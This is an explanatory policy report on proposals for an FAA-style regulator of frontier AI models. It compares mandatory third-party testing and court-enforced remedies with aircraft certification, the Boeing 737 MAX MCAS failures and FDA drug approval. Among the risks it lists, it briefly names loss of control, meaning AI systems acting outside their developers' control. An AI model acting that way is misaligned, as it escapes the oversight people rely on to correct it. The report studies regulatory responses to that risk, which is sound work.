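# An FAA-style regulator for frontier AI: mandatory third-party testing, court-enforced remedies and the limits of agency power

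## The 2026 proposal and how it came about

In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, asked governments to regulate its industry roughly as they regulate aviation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the reasons in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and the company published a more detailed proposal alongside it, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). Developers of the most capable models would have to open them to outside evaluators, and government would gain the legal power to block or reverse dangerous releases. Amodei's example was the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve an aircraft design before a manufacturer can sell planes of that type. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that these ideas went far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington.

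### Frontier models and the four listed risks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and 22 other researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies narrowed the term to models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The word "could" matters because many of the rules they proposed would apply before anyone knows what a new model can do. They gave three reasons such models are hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and escape notice in testing, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is widely used, and models can spread quickly beyond their developer's control.

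Anthropic's proposal concerns four risks. The first two are biological weapons, which a model without safeguards could make much easier to develop, and offensive cyber operations, in which a model finds and exploits flaws in software. The third is loss of control, meaning AI systems that act outside their developers' control. The last is automated research and development, included because AI that speeds up AI research could worsen the other three. The list is deliberately short and omits bias, privacy and misinformation, although Amodei had suggested in 2023 that safety tests might cover them too.

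### Disclosure, testing and licensing

A disclosure rule requires a company to publish its safety practices but lets it decide whether to release a model. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is one such rule. According to Anthropic's endorsement of the bill, large developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk before deploying powerful new models, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. They face fines if they break their published commitments.

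A testing rule requires someone to examine the product but does not necessarily give anyone the power to act on the results. For example, a 2023 presidential order required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government, but did not require approval based on them. Licensing adds that power and keeps the product off the market until a regulator approves it.

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) asked how well this last kind of rule, which they call approval regulation, would suit AI, using the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their model. They argue that its strength comes from combining mandatory tests with a veto. A drug company follows the regulator's rules for clinical trials because it needs the results to get its product approved. It also has more drugs in development, so it has a reason to stay in good standing. Most of the cost to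 companies comes from the experiments, not the regulator's final decision. Without the veto, a bad test result may embarrass a developer but creates no legal obstacle.

### Earlier calls for a licensing agency

The idea of such an agency for software is more than a decade old. The legal scholar Ryan Calo proposed a Federal Robotics Commission in 2014, and Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, argued that certain complex and dangerous algorithms should need federal approval before sale. The idea reached a much larger audience in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that he would create an agency that licensed AI efforts above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence (quoted in a history of the idea by the AI Now Institute, a policy research group). Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues listed licensing among several options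 for enforcing safety standards. The most detailed plan came in *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapted the FAA's procedure for approving aircraft types. A developer would need permission before it began to train a large model. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and on an experiment to show that the model met each one, and the developer could deploy the model only after it passed.

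Opposition also came early. In the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson warned that licensing would bring technological stagnation. Carpenter and Ezell worried instead that drug regulation was a poor model for AI. Drug regulators deal with an identifiable molecule, and they mostly know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and how to estimate their probability. With frontier AI, it is hard even to define the regulated product, and nobody can yet estimate the probability of some possible harms. By May 2025 Altman had changed his position and was telling senators that prior government approval of models would be "disastrous", as Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reported. In September 2026 he was again more supportive of government review, at least under a voluntary scheme. Axios'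 *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) quoted him calling the Trump administration's review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process".

### From disclosure to binding rules

Anthropic's position also changed over time. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) told a Senate subcommittee in July that new models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and again before release. He was already comparing AI to cars and airplanes. He accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and said this might be necessary. He also said that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, far behind aircraft testing.

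Two years later, Anthropic asked for much less. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, published in July 2025, it proposed only disclosure rules, which would help policymakers judge whether further regulation was needed. It called rigid government standards "especially counterproductive" because evaluation methods go out of date within months. That September it endorsed SB 53, praising the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, an unsuccessful California bill from 2024. It later supported similar laws in New York and Illinois.

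Amodei explains this caution by pointing to Anthropic's experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules it applies to its own models. He writes that when a company fixes a list of safety requirements for models that do not exist yet, the least important requirements can end up taking 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks turn out to be missing from the list. A statute is much harder to rewrite than a company's own policy.

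Claude Mythos Preview followed, and Amodei treats it as the turning point. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown, serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine. It did nearly all of this work without human steering.

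Anthropic held the model back from general release and gave it to large technology companies and maintainers of critical software, so that they could repair their systems first. Anthropic reported that by 22 May it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Checking and patching the flaws had replaced finding them as the bottleneck.

Anthropic attributes the model's strength in security to its general ability to understand and modify complex software, and says it did not set out to build a specialised hacking tool. A law aimed at "cyber models" would therefore be misdirected, because the dangerous skill comes with the useful one and has to be found by testing the general model. Anthropic also held the model back by its own choice. SB 53 could make a developer publish its risk assessment but could not stop a release. In the week of Amodei's essay,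 about two months after the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described as the first public model in the Mythos class. A rival with an equally capable model might have released it without that delay.

Still, Mythos Preview is evidence about only one of the four listed risks. For the others, Amodei offers forecasts. He writes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI may not be far behind. The science of testing had not matured in the meantime, and Anthropic concedes in the framework that a mature set of independent evaluators does not yet exist. The company changed its position between July 2025 and June 2026 because its estimate of the danger had risen. Its earlier worry that evaluation methods become outdated within months is still fair.

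### Amodei's argument

Amodei begins by contrasting the pace of AI with that of legislation. He writes that AI models could hardly program at all four years earlier and now write most of the leading AI companies' software, while Congress can take several years to pass a law. He takes seriously the usual objections to early regulation, that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs and that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. While the risks were vague, his answer to both problems was disclosure, because it would produce the evidence for precise laws later. He no longer considers disclosure enough because "now the risks are clearly here."

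For the next stage he compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill large numbers of people if they are badly designed or operated. He therefore proposes mandatory testing and auditing for frontier models, with government able to block or reverse the release of any that fall short of high safety standards. Either a government agency or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government could do the testing.

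His enthusiasm does not extend to premarket approval in general. Elsewhere in the essay, he complains that a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he wants drug regulators to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some trials. He fears too little control over AI itself but too much over the products it will help to invent.

The power to block a model is an obvious weapon for a government that wants to punish one company or favour another, and Amodei asks for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He would confine the power to the four listed risks. The framework adds a menu of further limits:

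- The agency might have to ask a court for each remedy instead of ordering it, perhaps with temporary restrictions or a faster lawsuit where a catastrophe is imminent.
- It might be able to act only on a fixed list of violations, and not on its own view of how risky a model is.
- It might have to hold all models of equal capability to the same standards, with a fast route to court for any developer that objects.

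Anthropic presents these as options to mix and match, and says that legislators could start with a lighter version.

The framework is less like FAA regulation than the comparison suggests. The FAA must approve a new aircraft design before the maker can sell it. The framework requires testing but not a license, so a developer can release a model without approval, and the agency intervenes if it finds a violation. This difference matters most for a model whose harm would be quick and hard to undo, since an agency that acts after release may act too late.

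Amodei thinks the most powerful systems may come to look less like airplanes and "more like weaponizable nuclear materials", perhaps relatively soon, and would then call for stricter measures than his current proposal. He gives severe biological risks as an example because attackers there have a strong advantage over defenders. He declines to propose those measures now because he thinks, as he did when he argued for waiting in 2024, that rules written before a danger has taken shape tend to miss it.

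On the day the proposal came out, Axios predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Anthropic had filed a draft for a stock-market listing earlier that month, which gave critics more reason for suspicion. The proposal exempts small companies through thresholds for computing power and for revenue or research spending, so the rules would not affect a start-up at first. But a competitor that grew past those thresholds would have to meet obligations that Anthropic already meets in part by choice. The suspicion is reasonable, but the rules could still be good ones.

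### From coverage to review

The proposed regime has five steps: coverage, evaluation, finding, remedy and review. Suppose a company releases a model that can break into hospital networks. Whether the law covers the company depends on its size and on how much computing power it uses to train its models. If the company is covered, an independent evaluator examines the model and the company's safeguards, reads the company's unredacted risk report, and publishes an opinion on it.

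The agency then has to make a finding, for which Anthropic lists four possible grounds: the company failed to complete or publish the required reports, the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, the evaluator had too little time or access, or the model, according to the assessments, poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards in place. After a finding, the remedy could be a fine, a ban on deploying further models until the company corrects the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on the use of a model already on the market. A judge reviews the agency's case before the remedy takes effect if the agency has to sue for it, and afterwards if the agency can issue the order itself.

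## How aircraft are certified, and what the Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed

The FAA's process for aircraft resembles the five steps that Anthropic proposes for AI models, but it starts with three approvals: one for the design, one for the factory and one for each finished aircraft. The agency can later order repairs, ground the aircraft or withdraw an approval. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had passed all three approvals before they crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

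### From application to airworthiness certificate

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides certification into seven phases. The manufacturer first briefs the agency on the proposed aircraft and applies for its certificates. The two sides then agree on the certification basis, the exact set of rules the design must meet. Most of these are existing regulations, but the FAA can write special conditions for features they do not anticipate. It can also grant exemptions or accept an alternative it judges equally safe.

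In the next step, the manufacturer drafts a plan for each rule, stating which tests, analyses, inspections or simulations will show that the aircraft meets it. The FAA checks that this method, called the means of compliance, is technically sound. *Certified Safe*, the 2024 plan for licensing AI models, borrowed these two steps.

The manufacturer then prepares its factory, which the FAA audits, and builds prototypes. Inspectors check that the prototypes match the design on paper before the FAA authorises official flight tests. Throughout the process, the manufacturer must prove that its aircraft complies. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an applicant must show that the design meets every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it showed this, and provide a statement certifying that it has complied. The FAA therefore reviews the manufacturer's evidence and depends on the manufacturer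 for many of the facts.

If the FAA accepts the case, it issues a type certificate, which approves the design. The manufacturer receives a production certificate once it has shown that its factory and suppliers can consistently build aircraft to that design. Finally, each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate.

The FAA says a new aircraft type takes between five and nine years to certify. An amended type certificate, which covers a new version of an approved design, typically takes three to five years. A manufacturer needs a new type certificate only if its changes are so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again. Boeing has never needed a new one for the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967.

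The FAA continues to oversee aircraft after approving their design. When a fault found in service could affect other aircraft of the same design, the agency issues an airworthiness directive, a binding instruction to inspect, repair or restrict all of them. The Department of Transportation (2020) counted 1,809 directives between 2013 and 2017, or about one a day. The system is designed on the assumption that certification will miss some faults, and it relies on catching them early in service.

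### Delegation to manufacturers' own staff

In the same five years the FAA also approved 4,173 modifications to existing aircraft and 10,340 new parts. Its certification service has a little over 1,300 staff, who must also oversee everything already flying. Federal law lets the agency delegate part of this work to qualified outside people and companies. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) created the present scheme, usually known as ODA, which expanded the range of tasks the agency could delegate to organisations and allowed more organisations to apply.

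Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees to check whether designs comply with FAA rules and, where the authorisation allows it, issue certificates. The manufacturer pays their salaries, but in this role they are supposed to represent the FAA.

The FAA says it has never allowed companies to certify themselves. It describes delegation as a way to expand the expertise available to it, points out that the practice dates from the 1920s, and argues that American aviation would probably have been stifled without it. European regulators run similar programmes, and Congress has told the FAA in several successive laws to speed up certification and delegate more. The agency adds that it stays directly involved in testing new and novel features, but its involvement with one such feature on the 737 MAX was poor.

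### How MCAS got through certification

Boeing was rushing to compete with the Airbus A320neo when it applied to certify the MAX in January 2012. It had promised Southwest Airlines, the first US customer, a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. These figures come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote the report and its judgments are harsh, but much of its evidence is Boeing's own emails and test records.

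The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, but MCAS acted on readings from only one of them.

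Boeing told FAA staff about MCAS at a briefing in May 2012, but only in two lines of a 482-slide presentation, according to a timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general reported in Insurance Journal (2020). Boeing presented it as a minor modification to an existing system that worked only at high speed. That November, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. House investigators found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about this test, and no rule required it to. In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to the older system, because calling it a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact".

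In March 2016, late in the programme, Boeing changed the MCAS software to work at low speeds and to move the tail surface more than four times as far. It still assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction within four seconds, and on that basis gave the system a safety rating low enough to avoid the more complex assessments. It did not analyse what the redesigned system would do if one or more components failed. Within hours of approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, but the official responsible did not know that the system had changed.

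FAA flight-test staff knew that Boeing had extended MCAS to work across a wider range of speeds, but the agency's offices communicated badly with each other and its certification engineers did not learn of the change. The FAA had at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but late in the process it delegated the final approval back to Boeing.

Boeing's delegated employees had seen several of the warning signs. One asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In 2016 one raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and about the system activating repeatedly. Colleagues discounted those concerns, which never reached the FAA. At least four delegated employees knew about the ten-second simulator test. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the delegated staff who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting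 it. The committee conceded that not every failure to tell the FAA broke its rules. For anyone designing a similar scheme, this is worse than a series of violations would have been, because people who represented the regulator could lawfully withhold safety information from it.

### The crashes and the grounding

On 28 October 2018 a false sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX bound for Jakarta. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut the power to the tail surface, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the crew had cut the power. The next day the aircraft took off with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes into the flight, killing all 189 people on board.

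The FAA's certification engineers reviewed MCAS in detail only after the first crash, and some of them had never before seen a full account of how it worked. In November 2018 the agency issued an emergency directive telling crews how to respond to the malfunction. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing redesigned the software, with a target date of 12 April 2019. In a December risk analysis, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 another faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

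The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, three days after the second crash and 135 days after the first. China, the European Union and Canada had already acted. The grounding lasted until November 2020.

The FAA had the legal power to avoid both of its failures. It could have refused the type certificate in 2017, but it did not know enough about MCAS to see a reason to do so. After the first crash it knew much more and could have grounded the aircraft at any time, but it judged that new instructions to pilots would be enough.

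*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a February 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. It faulted that process for giving too little guidance on putting new technology into old designs and for not ensuring that Boeing's delegated staff were adequately independent. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had just 47 employees, as World of Aviation reported from the audit, and its engineers struggled to balance certification work with supervising Boeing's delegated staff.

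### What has changed since 2020

Before the MAX returned to service, the FAA addressed three faults in MCAS. The system relied on one sensor, could activate repeatedly, and had too much power over the tail surface. Congress changed the certification process through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. The act amended the certification statute so that makers of large airliners must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. It also added requirements for safety assessments and for studying how pilots react, and it set up an expert panel on Boeing's safety culture, which made 53 recommendations to Boeing and the FAA in 2024. In 2022 the FAA required companies with an ODA to investigate every allegation that managers had interfered with delegated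 staff and to report the results. It also gave those employees a clear way to reach its officials at any time.

Approvals have become much slower. The MAX 8, the first version of the MAX, took about 14 months from first flight to certification and the MAX 9 took ten, according to Air Data News' *FAA expects Boeing 737 MAX 7 certification by summer*. The MAX 10 first flew in June 2021, and the FAA certified it more than five years later, on 20 October 2026. Broderick, in *How The Boeing 737 MAX Crashes Derailed A Century Of Delegation*, attributes the longer timelines partly to the extra scrutiny that the 2020 law requires.

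Some of that time went into fixing design problems. The FAA (2026) approved the smaller MAX 7 on 3 August, after what it called almost a decade of review. It had required new flight-control software, better crew alerts and a redesigned anti-ice system. The old anti-ice system could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. The agency had also done or directly reviewed much of the work on flight controls and safety assessments, the areas where it had known too little about MCAS.

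Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that the MAX 10 is the first airliner to go through certification under the full 2020 law. Its programme included nearly 1,000 test flights. Its approval also triggered two deadlines for the rest of the MAX fleet. From October 2027, a newly built MAX cannot get an airworthiness certificate unless it has an additional safeguard against false angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence erroneous stall and overspeed warnings. From October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash, nobody may fly an older MAX without them.

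The FAA has also returned some of the work it took from Boeing. It stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA capped MAX production at 38 a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* (2026). From September 2025 the FAA and Boeing issued certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks. On 17 July the FAA (2026) announced that the two had recorded comparable quality findings over eight months, and it let Boeing certify all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again.

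Alternating weeks between FAA and Boeing inspectors was a sensible test, and regulators rarely get such a direct comparison. But it covered only whether finished aircraft match an approved design. Boeing's delegated staff had failed on MCAS at an earlier stage, when judging the design itself. Boeing's staff also knew throughout the trial that the FAA was comparing their work with its own. The inspector general's office still lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open. One asks the FAA to update its rule on changed products to deal with new technology in old designs.

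### Suspensions, groundings and fines

The FAA's main power over a company is its control of the company's certificate. Under section 44709 of Title 49 of the US Code, the agency can reinspect an aircraft, a factory or an airline at any time. It can also amend, suspend or revoke a certificate, without a judge's permission, if it decides that safety and the public interest require it. In ordinary cases it must first tell the holder the charges and hear the holder's answer. The holder can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency. An appeal suspends the order until the board rules. The board hears the evidence itself and is not bound by the FAA's findings of fact. The holder can appeal the board's decision to a federal court of appeals.

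If the FAA declares an emergency, its order takes effect immediately and stays in force during any appeal. The certificate holder has 48 hours to ask the board to review whether there is an emergency. The board must answer within five days and decide the whole case within 60. The FAA used an earlier version of this power in June 1979, when it suspended the DC-10's type certificate for about five weeks after a crash in Chicago killed 273 people. The FAA can act more slowly in less urgent cases. In October 2019, almost a year after the Lion Air crash, it revoked the repair certificate of Xtra Aerospace, the Florida workshop that had rebuilt the plane's faulty sensor. The FAA had found that Xtra failed to keep proper records for nearly a decade.

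The FAA used a different legal route to ground the MAX in 2019, an emergency order that prohibited airlines from flying it. The FAA can issue such an order without notice when safety requires immediate action. Boeing kept its type certificate. Any challenge to the order had to go to a court of appeals, and the aircraft would have stayed grounded in the meantime unless the court suspended the order.

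Fines follow a different process, and a judge may be involved much earlier. The U.S. Code's *Civil penalties* section, as it stood in August 2026, sets a general maximum of $75,000 per violation, or $1,100 for an individual or small business, before any adjustment for inflation. Each day or each flight can count as a separate violation. The FAA can impose smaller penalties itself. An administrative law judge, who works within the executive branch, hears these cases. The head of the FAA decides any appeal, and a federal court of appeals can review the outcome. If the company still does not pay, the government can sue to collect, and under the U.S. Code (2018) the court may not reconsider liability or the amount.

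The FAA has to sue in federal district court to seek a civil penalty above a certain amount, which Stanford Law School puts at $50,000 for individuals and small businesses and $400,000 for everyone else. Those thresholds predate a 2024 law that raised the general maximum fine from $25,000 to $75,000, and they may have risen too. In these cases, the U.S. Code's *Actions to recover civil penalties* section lets either side ask for a jury to decide disputed facts. The code's *Enforcement by the Department of Transportation* section also lets the FAA ask a district court to enforce the agency's rules and orders.

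| FAA action | Who decides first | When it takes effect | Where the company can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary suspension or revocation of a certificate | FAA | After any NTSB appeal | NTSB, then a court of appeals |
| Emergency suspension or revocation | FAA | At once | NTSB within days, then a court of appeals |
| Emergency grounding of a fleet | FAA | At once | Court of appeals |
| Smaller fine | FAA | After a hearing and any appeals | Court of appeals |
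| Larger fine | District court | After judgment | Court of appeals |

Under aviation law, the FAA needs a court's approval before it can impose a large fine, which punishes past conduct, but it can ground an entire fleet on its own authority. The main dispute over Anthropic's draft bill is whether an AI regulator should have the same freedom. Fines alone would have been a weak deterrent for Boeing, which had far more money at stake in the Southwest contract. The grounding, by contrast, kept the whole 737 MAX fleet out of service for 20 months.

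### How far the comparison with AI goes

The MAX case resembles AI regulation more closely than aviation in general does. The dangerous part was software, Boeing changed it late in development, and the people who fully understood it worked for the company. A regulator of frontier models would face the same disadvantage, and probably a greater one, since the FAA had decades of experience with the 737. A legal veto would help the regulator only if developers also had to report test results and late changes. Congress tried to close that gap for aircraft in 2020.

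In other respects aviation is a much easier field to regulate, because a type certificate approves one fixed design and airliner designs change slowly. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft from the 1960s, so a five-year review was tolerable. AI developers bring out new models every few months. A review that long would approve models that had been obsolete for most of that time. Even if a developer leaves a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) unchanged, the model's abilities also depend on the tools and instructions that people give it after release.

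Aviation's second advantage is that engineers know how aircraft can fail. They can list the parts, ask what happens when each one breaks, and test the answer. Boeing could have done this with the redesigned MCAS, and a proper analysis of a single failed sensor might well have exposed the fault before anyone died. Once investigators understood the fault, Boeing could repair it. A frontier model has no comparable list of parts with known functions. This is a bigger problem for some of the four listed risks than for others. For offensive cyber operations, testers can let a model attack a copy of a real system and see whether it gets in. Loss of control is much harder to test for, because nobody has a complete list of the ways it could happen.

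Above all, frontier AI lacks accident data. The FAA handles over 16 million flights a year, and when two nearly new aircraft of the same model crashed within five months, the pattern was obvious. Investigators then found the cause from flight recorders and wreckage. Widely used AI models also produce much evidence about minor failures, and a regulator could learn from near misses, as aviation does. But minor failures are a poor guide to how likely a model is to help someone make a biological weapon. The FAA could make its December 2018 estimate of 15 further crashes because it had a fleet in service and an accident to work from. An AI regulator would have neither when deciding whether to block a model, and would have to rely on tests and its own judgement of what the results mean.

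## How drugs are approved and removed from sale

Like a future AI regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to judge a product before the public has used it. It requires the manufacturer to test each new drug on people and doesn't allow the drug to be sold until it is satisfied with the results. As Carpenter and Ezell recount, the first federal drug law, in 1906, only let officials inspect medicines already on sale and remove bad ones. In 1938 Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it, and in 1962 it also required proof that the drug worked.

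### Trials and the application

Under the U.S. *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938), as amended, nobody may sell a new drug across state lines without an approved application. The company behind the drug, called the sponsor, first tests it on animals and sends the results to the FDA when it applies to begin human trials. According to Ohio State University's *Drug Development Process*, the sponsor cannot recruit volunteers until 30 days after the FDA receives that application, or until it has met all the agency's requests.

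The trials come in three phases. Phase 1 tests for toxic effects, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests the drug in as many as several hundred patients, for up to two years. Phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years and supplies most of the safety data, because rare or slow side effects show up only in larger and longer trials. MedShadow's *Clinical Research Phase Studies* reports that 70% of drugs get through the first phase and 33% through the second. The FDA's figure for the third is 25 to 30%. At these rates, six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter human trials complete all three phases.

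The sponsor then submits a new drug application, which contains the trial reports, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. In *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration*, a dispute over a drug the agency had rejected, a federal appeals court stated that the sponsor bears the burden of showing that its drug is safe and effective. The FDA does not have to show that the drug is dangerous, and the application fails if the trials are inconclusive.

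The law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, and the agency has considerable freedom to decide how much evidence is enough. It long expected two successful trials, although since 1997 the law has let it accept one trial with other supporting evidence, such as animal studies or results from similar drugs. In February 2026 two of its leaders made the single trial the normal requirement (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). Former FDA officials were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained that the two leaders had predicted a surge in drug development without citing any evidence. The change may be smaller than it sounds, since a cancer-drug developer told BioSpace,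 in *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, that she had not run two trials for an approval since the 1990s. Draft guidance followed in June, which Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) describes as putting the one-trial standard at the centre of development planning. The agency did not need a vote in Congress for these 2026 changes. An AI law with a similarly general standard would also let whoever ran the agency largely decide how strict it was.

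### Deadlines, fees and outside reviewers

The FDA aims to decide most standard applications within ten months of accepting them for review, and urgent ones within six. Companies fund much of this work through fees. An application that includes clinical data costs $4,600,753 in fiscal year 2027, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. The fee is due on submission, so it does not depend on the decision, and small businesses can ask the agency to waive it for their first application. The agency expects about $1.5 billion in base revenue from the fees that year, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. Congress introduced the fees in 1992 to speed up reviews. It must renew them every five years, and the current authority ends in September 2027.

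The FDA's own staff review drug applications. For some low- and moderate-risk medical devices, a manufacturer can instead pay an FDA-accredited outside organisation to review the application. That organisation makes a recommendation, and the FDA makes the final decision. Devices in the highest risk class, which generally need clinical trials, do not qualify. Proposals for AI, by contrast, tend to rely on independent evaluators for the most dangerous models, because governments lack expertise in evaluating them.

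The agency can also approve a drug before the sponsor has shown that it helps patients live longer or feel better. Under accelerated approval, which dates from 1992, the sponsor can rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that should predict the benefit. It must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. This gets drugs to patients earlier, but the agency has to make sure the later trial happens, and sponsors have less reason to hurry once they are selling the drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to further research.

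### Approving too much or too little

Stricter approval requirements make a regulator less likely to approve a harmful product but more likely to delay a good one. In the early 1960s thalidomide, a new treatment for morning sickness, caused birth defects in thousands of babies in western Europe. The application to sell it in the United States was still pending, and an FDA reviewer had serious doubts about its safety, according to the Congressional Research Service. The scandal led to the stricter 1962 law.

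The other error, approving a product too late, is less dramatic. In June 2026 the FDA approved bemotrizinol, a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, wants mandatory vetting of frontier models but cites this case as a warning that the FDA can take years or even decades to act.

It is hard to say whether approving bad drugs or delaying good ones does more harm. Doctors could identify the children whom thalidomide harmed, but nobody can identify the people who would have avoided skin cancer with a better sunscreen. Any estimate of the harm from delay therefore depends on guesses about how many people would have used the product and how much it would have helped them. Because the people harmed by delay are so hard to identify, officials rarely face a public inquiry for delaying a good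 drug. They may face one for approving a bad drug, so they have a reason to be too cautious.

If 70 to 75% of the drugs that enter phase 3 go no further, an FDA rule that let companies sell after phase 2 would put many ineffective or unsafe drugs on the market. Not all of the dropped drugs would be ineffective or unsafe, since companies also drop drugs for commercial reasons. Nobody has a comparable figure for the share of frontier AI models that would fail a rigorous test for the four listed risks, so nobody can say how much a six-month delay would improve safety.

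Sexton suggests releasing AI models in stages, starting with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure. Anthropic did roughly this with Mythos Preview. Staged release should reduce the harm both from releasing a dangerous model and from delaying a useful one, at least for cyber risks, because the people who can repair the flaws get access before everyone else. Drug trials are also staged, with each phase exposing more people than the last.

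### Withdrawals, suspensions and recalls

After approval, a manufacturer must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days of learning of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medical Product Regulation* (2023). The FDA can respond by requiring new trials, changing the label or restricting who may distribute or use the drug.

The FDA can also withdraw its approval, after giving the company notice and the chance of a hearing. It can do so if experience or tests show the drug to be unsafe, or if new evidence, taken together with the old, means the drug "is not shown to be safe". In the second case, the company still carries the burden of proof years after approval, and serious new doubts can be enough for withdrawal. The FDA can also withdraw approval if the drug lacks substantial evidence of effectiveness or if its application contained a false statement about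 something important.

One withdrawal came before the U.S. Supreme Court in 1973. A company sold products containing citrus bioflavonoid, a plant compound, under approvals from before 1962, which had required proof only of safety. The FDA asked for evidence that the products worked. When the company submitted no adequate and well-controlled studies, the agency withdrew the approvals. It did not have to show that the products had hurt anyone, and it had refused to pause its proceedings while the company sued. The company argued in court that a clause in the 1962 law exempted its products, and it lost. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc* (1973), the Court said that the FDA must refuse or withdraw approval where substantial evidence is lacking.

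A company can challenge a withdrawal in a federal court of appeals. The court must accept the FDA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (1972) noted in a case about a drug for vertigo. This gives the FDA a stronger position than the FAA has in ordinary certificate cases, where an independent board hears the evidence afresh.

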